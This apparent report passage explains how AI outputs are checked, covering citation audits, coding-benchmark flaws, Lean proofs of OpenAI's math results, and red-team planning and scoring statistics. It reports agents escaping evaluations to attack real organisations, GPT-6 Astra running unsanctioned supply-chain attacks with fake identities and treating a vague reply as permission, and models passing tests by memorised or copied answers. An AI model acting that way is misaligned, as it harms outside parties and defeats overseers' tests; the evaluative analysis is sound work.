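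For each faulty sentence in the report, the method compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. If nothing there supports it, the orchestrator invented it. If only uncited material supports it, the orchestrator should not have used it. If cited material supports it, the orchestrator may have dropped the citation or kept only some of the citations the sentence needed. If the orchestrator made none of these mistakes, the method repeats the test on the component that supplied the material.

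Hirsch and colleagues applied this to 20 research tasks. In AI-Q, an agent from Nvidia, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator. About 31 percent of all AI-Q's errors were inventions, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, an agent that uses a smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic cited to a page that did not contain it.

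The 84.7 percent figure probably overstates the orchestrator's role. The method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested the components separately, 70.8 percent of the researcher's sentences contained a mistake, compared with 30.9 percent of the orchestrator's. The method also matched human labels on only 76 percent of 50 test sentences.

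The diagnosis still led to two simple repairs. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5 percent to just under 70 percent. Those averages have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

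### Medicine and law

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises an early audit in medicine by Wu and colleagues (2025), which found that the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

A quotation from the source should be easier to check than a link to a long guideline. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Across 222 synthetic questions, Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them, compared with 75.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 78.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, the best model.

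Most of Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a quotation might warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin but not show that ibuprofen also irritates the stomach. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, Opus 5's share rose to 85.1 percent. The sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. This is much less dangerous than inventing medical advice, but a clinician still can't verify the answer from the quotation alone.

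The best-known evidence from law is now mainly of historical interest, because it can't show how often current versions of the tools fail. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues asked commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 more than 200 questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent. The legal tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of answers, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes that range. These tools retrieved real legal documents before answering, so the study was early evidence that retrieval does not prevent false claims about sources.

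Lawyers have also filed citations from chatbots without checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court sanctioned a lawyer for submitting a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reported that it listed 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

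The count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Charlotin also notes that the database does not cover every fake citation. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more closely.

Riana Pfefferkorn explains on a Stanford law site that the database includes not only invented cases but also false quotations, misrepresented decisions and real cases that later courts had overturned. Looking up a case name exposes only the invented cases. To catch the other errors, a lawyer has to read the decision and check whether it is still good law.

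### What search improves, and what citations do to trust

Search appears to have reduced invented references. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Walters and Wilder (2023), in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Amani and colleagues found that assistants with search invented only 1 to 2 percent of addresses. The later models are also better in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference.

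Amani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by rerunning prompts for which a model had chosen to search, with search switched off. On a five-point scale, search raised the factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude had searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 140 for GPT, so it may often have searched when it could have answered correctly without searching. The scores came from a model judge that was within one point of human raters only 67 to 77 percent of the time.

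*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) found that people trusted chatbot answers with citations more than those without, even when the citations were random. The answers had zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so those who did may already have been more suspicious. A clinic that adds unchecked citations to its assistant's answers could therefore make patients more confident in bad advice.

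## Checking answers with tests, running code and formal proofs

A machine can check some answers by running a procedure that settles whether they are right. Suppose the medical assistant tells the man that 5 mg of warfarin on four days and 4 mg on three days comes to 32 mg a week. A program can redo the sum, and because it wasn't trained on the assistant's data, it won't repeat the assistant's mistakes.

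Recomputing a number shows only that it follows from the inputs, so the sum would pass even if the assistant had misread the man's prescription. A unit test checks whether code gives the expected result for one chosen input, and a property test checks whether a rule holds for many inputs. A formal proof establishes that a statement holds in every case it covers. All of these checks compare an output with a specification, and Kekatos and colleagues point out that nobody can check that a system is correct without first defining "correct".

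### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the clinic wants to remind patients to wait at least four hours between doses of paracetamol. It asks a model for a function that calculates the hours since the last dose, using a 24-hour clock. The last two lines are unit tests.

```python
def hours_since(last, now):
    return now - last

assert hours_since(8, 14) == 6
assert hours_since(9, 13) == 4
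```

Both tests pass, but neither covers an interval that crosses midnight. If the man took a dose at 22:00 and asks again at 03:00, the function should return 5. A third test, `hours_since(22, 3) == 5`, fails because the function returns −19.

A property test could have found this bug without anyone thinking to test times that cross midnight. It would check that, for any starting hour and any gap shorter than a day, the function returns that gap. The function fails on 276 of the 576 combinations of whole hours (24 × 24). Changing its second line to `return (now - last) % 24`, which adds 24 to negative results, makes it pass all 576.

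Testing every combination of whole hours amounts to a proof for those inputs. Most functions accept far too many inputs to test them all, so property tests usually try a random sample and can miss a rare failure.

The repaired function can still mislead a patient. If the man took his last dose at 22:00 on Monday and asks at 23:00 on Tuesday, it returns 1 hour instead of 25, and he waits for no reason. The function still satisfies the rule, which covers only gaps shorter than a day. To find this fault, someone has to think about how patients will use the reminder.

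### Audits of two coding benchmarks

Developers use unit tests to measure how well models write software. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to fix the code. The model's fix has to pass the tests that came with the original programmers' fix, as well as older tests of the surrounding code. The model doesn't see these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

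That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, each examined by at least six engineers. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details missing from the problem description. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. A further 5.1 percent had other faults.

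OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so such tests are probably much more common among these problems than among the other 362. At least 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, are flawed, and there may be more because the audit did not cover the rest.

Choosing problems that o3 often failed also made the audit likely to miss tests that are too weak. If a test accepts incomplete fixes, o3 may pass it every time, so the auditors never see the problem. The audit was therefore much better at finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept incorrect ones.

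OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

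This audit did look for weak tests. They were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly specific tests. That range is lower partly because it counts only tasks that a correct solution would fail.

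### Passing the test without doing the task

Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through. Others are harder to explain, since a model can't easily guess an unstated requirement.

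A model may pass a test because it remembers the answer from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems.

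A model may also look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says that more than half of apparent successes may be retrieved answers. That figure is secondhand and comes from a marketing blog, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

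Passes of this kind make a model look more capable than it is. Testers can remove the change history, write new problems that were never public, and choose inputs after the model has submitted its code. A model that had memorised the two clock tests could write a function that returns 6 for one and 4 for the other, but the function would fail almost immediately on random inputs.

### What a proof checker establishes

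Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks every step. A complete proof contains no steps marked "sorry", Lean's word for a gap, and adds no axioms of its own. Anyone with the code can run the check again without having to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

Lean cannot tell whether the theorem is the one its author meant. Suppose someone asks a model to show that two cubes can add up to a third cube. For positive whole numbers this is impossible, by Fermat's Last Theorem. The model returns this proof, and Lean accepts it:

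```lean
theorem cubes : ∃ x y z : ℕ, x^3 + y^3 = z^3 :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line states that there are natural numbers x, y and z for which the equation holds. The second line uses 0 for all three. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0 + 0 = 0, so the proof is valid. Adding the conditions `0 < x` and `0 < y` would give the intended statement, which has no proof. Only someone who reads the first line and knows the question would notice the difference.

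A similar dispute arose over a much harder theorem after OpenAI announced, on October 26, 2026, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on a Columbia University site, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem specifically excludes that form unless other properties accompany it. The critic objects to what OpenAI said it had proved, so the objection could be right even if the Lean proof has no errors.

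A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ with a false proof, which factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the statement but not the argument they had asked the model to translate.

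This can happen because the usual procedure lets a model keep revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to find a different one to succeed. It then passes the check without doing the task, like a coding model that copies an old fix.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five more. The Lean code therefore does not establish the paper's stronger bound, and a mathematician who relied on that lemma in new work would have no formal proof of it.

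They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution to the problem from the paper's. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. But this result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular theorem with its translation, as they did for Navier–Stokes.

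### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. On October 6 it released a far larger collection, much of it without Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model produced from roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

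*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure for the main results at the end of November.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also corrected proofs, claims and assumptions in 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding them.

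Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error. Without that check, one mistake can affect several papers because many of the manuscripts rely on one another. For example, Leech and colleagues note that a claimed answer to a famous question about equations with fractional solutions depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

The result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, shows what a good formal proof can add. The 199-page manuscript claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematics library, so a specialist can compare it with the claim without reading the manuscript. Leech and colleagues also point to a replication of the formal check outside OpenAI.

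Other Lean files prove less than a reader might assume. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In a November 12 post quoted by the Mathstodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), he reported that the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His count includes theorems with any Lean code, so it can't be combined with the 42 percent figure for results that have a complete proof.

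Outside mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has released. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

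Infobae's November article quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which make up more than half. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

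## How a red-team evaluation is run and scored

Unit tests and proofs check an output against a written rule. Red-teamers look for inputs that make a system fail, including ones that nobody thought to write a rule about. A clinic could ask a few colleagues to try to make its medical assistant omit the warfarin warning, and a single success would reveal a fault worth fixing. To find out how often such attempts succeed, or whether a new version is safer than the old one, the clinic also needs to plan the evaluation before it begins.

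### Planning the test

The plan begins by defining a harm specifically enough that reviewers scoring an answer will rarely disagree about whether it occurred, such as "tells someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe" rather than "gives unsafe medical advice".

The threat model then describes the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model by a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded, the range of attackers' goals, and the conditions they work under, such as their information and resources. The clinic's attacker might be a patient with a headache who has ten minutes and no technical skill, and who is willing to claim that a doctor approved the ibuprofen. The evaluation needs a separate threat model, and probably different testers, for a criminal who wants other patients' records.

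Testers also have to record exactly what they are testing: the model version, its hidden instructions, the settings that control randomness, the library of guidelines and any filters that block questions or answers. Testing with the filters on measures what a user would encounter, while turning them off measures what the model would do if someone got past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has switched off developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, to test the models without them.

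The budget limits the number of attempts, the time and the computing power. A small budget can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, so the same limit would also have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

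### Who does the attacking

Expert testers cost the most per hour, but they can follow up a strange answer and invent attacks that no list contains. AISI's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert time are a useful measure of how hard a system is to break, although a different team might need more or fewer.

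A public competition brings in many more people and ideas, but the organisers have to pay for prizes and for staff to sort the entries. Entrants tend to concentrate on whatever wins, so a competition is better for finding unexpected attacks than for estimating how often ordinary users would succeed.

A fixed set of prompts takes a lot of work to write but little to run again, and it tests every version of the system on the same questions. It reveals only the kinds of failure its writers thought of. The prompts may also be in a model's training data, as happened with the coding benchmarks.

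Automated attackers are models that write the prompts and often adjust them after each response. They can make thousands of attempts for the price of the computing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so automation is no longer limited to crude attacks. But a program that searches for one kind of failure can miss another that a person would notice immediately.

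### Containing the test

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation.

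Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI had a similar incident on 28 July. Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

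AISI had connected those agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI notes that AISI told the agents which networks they were allowed to attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had also switched off the filters.

These incidents suggest several checks on the test environment. Before the run, someone should try to reach the outside world from inside the environment. The instructions should state what the agents may attack and how they may use any connection they have. During the run, someone outside the environment should monitor its traffic and be able to stop the test.

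A faulty environment can also spoil the measurement. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Nobody outside was at risk, but a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside such a network, but not whether they could have got in.

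### Scoring the outputs

Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, describes its scoring system in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders score how harmful the request is before they read the response, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target.

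The two scores together determine a finding's severity. A working scanner for security weaknesses is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a dangerous job into several harmless-looking requests.

Scale also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Otherwise a medical assistant could earn a perfect safety score by refusing every question about medicines.

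### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts judged successful}}{\text{all attempts}}.$$

Researchers use different trial units, though. An attempt may be one response, one prompt with many responses, or a whole campaign. When testers try each prompt several times and count it as broken if any try succeeds, the rate can rise very quickly. If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, then

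$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ = 2 percent, the probability of at least one success is 18 percent for 10 tries, 64 percent for 50 and 98 percent for 200. A report could truthfully give any of these figures for the same assistant.

An attack's average success rate on a single try isn't enough to predict the result of repeated tries. Suppose testers have 100 prompts. Against one assistant, every prompt works 2 percent of the time. Against another, two prompts always work and the other 98 never do. The average success rate is 2 percent for both, but after 50 tries per prompt, about 64 prompts will have worked at least once against the first assistant and only two against the second.

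Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts, sampling 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, which make word choice most random. The share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many prompts went from almost never working to working occasionally.

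The threat model determines which figure matters. The single-try rate applies to a patient who asks once, but an attacker with a script can keep trying, so for that threat the clinic should look at the rate for as many tries as its system would allow.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published success rates often can't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They consider a comparison sound when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

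One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89 percent of prompts against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 percent for an established attack. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each prompt for their own attack and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to be harmful, but they generated only one response per prompt for the established attack. Even a prompt that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap between 89 and 31 percent doesn't show which attack is better.

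Repeating the same prompt was a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the prompts worked at least once. The best specialised attack in the earlier study had scored 88 percent, though with a different judge.

The prompts also have to represent the harm being tested. Those 160 prompts were supposed to request content that AI companies prohibit, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities, so a model that helpfully answered the other nine would have looked unsafe without clearly breaking the policy.

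Judges can distort a comparison even when both systems face the same prompts. Let $w$ be the true share of responses that are harmful, $a$ the judge's false-accept rate (harmful responses that it passes) and $r$ its false-reject rate (harmless responses that it flags). On average, the measured rate is

$$w(1-a) + (1-w)r.$$

Suppose two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. If the judge passes 24 percent of the first system's harmful responses and flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful responses is 46 percent. If it passes 10 percent of the second system's harmful responses and flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60 percent. The second system looks worse, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's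 error rates separately for each system and each method of attack.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model being tested, so testers can change the rate without changing the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend these criticisms to red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure. If a tester gets the medical assistant to recommend ibuprofen even once, the clinic has a fault to fix, whatever the attack success rate is.

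### Attacking an assistant's accuracy

Red-teamers can also test whether a model's answers are faithful to the evidence it is given. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), an attacker model reads a passage and writes a question meant to draw out an answer that the passage doesn't support. A target model answers using the passage, and three jury models vote on whether its answer is faithful.

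Some of the questions contain a false premise. One asks how the Normans' origins in southern France influenced their architecture, though the passage doesn't say they came from there. In the clinic's version, the assistant would be given the guideline and a patient's question, "Since ibuprofen is the safest painkiller with warfarin, how many can I take?" A faithful answer corrects the premise before mentioning a dose.

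Alotaibi and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, using 500 passages and eight attacker models. The table gives the percentage of answers that the jury marked unfaithful.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehension question | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Simple factual question | 5.10 | 5.08 |
| Question with a false premise | 7.60 | 7.90 |

False premises roughly doubled the rate compared with hard questions. The choice of attacker made a bigger difference. Against the 70B model, the rate ranged from 1.67 percent for the weakest attacker to 13.00 percent for the strongest. The strongest attacker was one of the smallest models in the test.

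The choice of judge affected the results most. When single models judged the 70B model's answers, the share they marked unfaithful ranged from 0.15 to 18.72 percent. The jury's verdicts matched those of GPT-4o, the reference judge, more than 93 percent of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.325. Because most answers were faithful, the jury could match GPT-4o that often and still disagree with it about many of the failures. One author also informally checked about 100 outputs from each experiment.

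The order of the three question types is therefore more believable than any of the percentages. Even the order could partly reflect the jury's mistakes, for example if jurors sometimes flag answers that repeat a false premise only to correct it. The attackers also never saw the target's answers, so the test doesn't cover patients who rephrase a question until they get the answer they want.

### Two recent tests and their conditions

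AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to attack. The team put it in simulated hacking exercises where it had to break into a named system, the record showed that all previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on. Another model simulated everything Astra's commands touched, so no real system was at risk. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

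Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, meaning that it tried to slip malicious code into outside software that the target used. In some of these runs, it created fake identities to deceive the software's maintainers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

The team designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour, and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it, so the 29.2 percent isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. However, some runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a fake account, so a larger budget might have produced a higher rate.

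The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it completed an attack in 4 of 49. In the original version of those scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs and always received the same automated reply to use its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs, it treated that reply as approval.

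Astra also often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave its doubts as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think it did this more than the older models, which may explain part of the gap between Astra and those models. The researchers still find the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

Astra and Sol ranked the other way round in a simulation that covered 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for seriously objectionable behaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better across a wide range of tasks and worse when it has a hard hacking challenge and no legitimate options left. A company that wants help with routine programming would learn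 more from the simulation, and one that plans to let the model run security tests unsupervised would learn more from AISI's result.

Scale tested six models in September 2026 to measure whether they would help a human attacker, and published the results in November. People wrote the 1,849 single-message prompts, which covered eight kinds of hacking skill and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. A model judge counted a response as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44 percent of prompts. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

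Judge error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 to 1. The judge would have had to flag a large share of the open-weight model's harmless responses and almost none of the other two models'. Judge error could more easily explain a difference of a few points between closed models. Scale has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells this kind of testing and has leading AI developers as clients. Its prompts were also single messages, whereas Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way.

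### Repairing and retesting

After a successful attack, the developer repairs the system and the testers try again. They should vary the attack as well as repeat it, because the developer may have fixed only the original phrasing. Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to ignore claims that a doctor has approved ibuprofen. The testers should repeat that claim, then say that a pharmacist or a nurse approved it, then ask in another language. They should also ask some ordinary questions about painkillers, in case the assistant has started refusing those.

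*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. On one "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, the failure rate fell from 55.4 percent for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work settings, Astra's rate was only two to three times lower than Sol's. Another possibility is that Astra recognised the honeypot as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists awareness of being evaluated among the limits of its results, and cautions that a test with no observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

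A repair can also lower the failure rate by making the system do less. When Alotaibi and colleagues limited summaries of Arabic texts to 50 words, the share that judges marked unfaithful fell from 7.2 to 5.0 percent. The same limit on the medical assistant's answers might remove a false statement about paracetamol, but it might also remove the maximum dose.

Later changes can undo a repair. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends red teaming in cycles, especially after a change to the application's structure. For the clinic, that means testing again when it replaces the model, rewrites the hidden instructions or connects the assistant to patients' records.

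## What a red-team result proves

Suppose a tester gets a clinic's AI assistant to tell a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, and a colleague gets the same answer by repeating the prompt. The clinic now knows that its assistant can make this mistake, however many later tests it passes. A null result, in which testers observe no failure, only puts a likely upper limit on how often the failure occurs under the test conditions.

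### What zero failures rule out

Say the clinic tries 520 independent prompts and gets no harmful answer. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of producing one, the chance that all $n$ prompts come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

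The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At a rate just below that bound, the assistant would give five or six harmful answers a day if patients asked it 1,000 such questions daily.

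The bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.57 percent, because that chance also depends on what the clinic had reason to believe before the test.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur's July 2026 analysis compares two hypotheses: an elevated harm rate $p_1$ and an acceptable rate $p_0$. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability of a clean test under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

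$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur usually sets $p_0$ at half of $p_1$, because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction in harm. With rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.073. A clinic that started at even odds would now put the chance of the elevated rate at about 7 percent.

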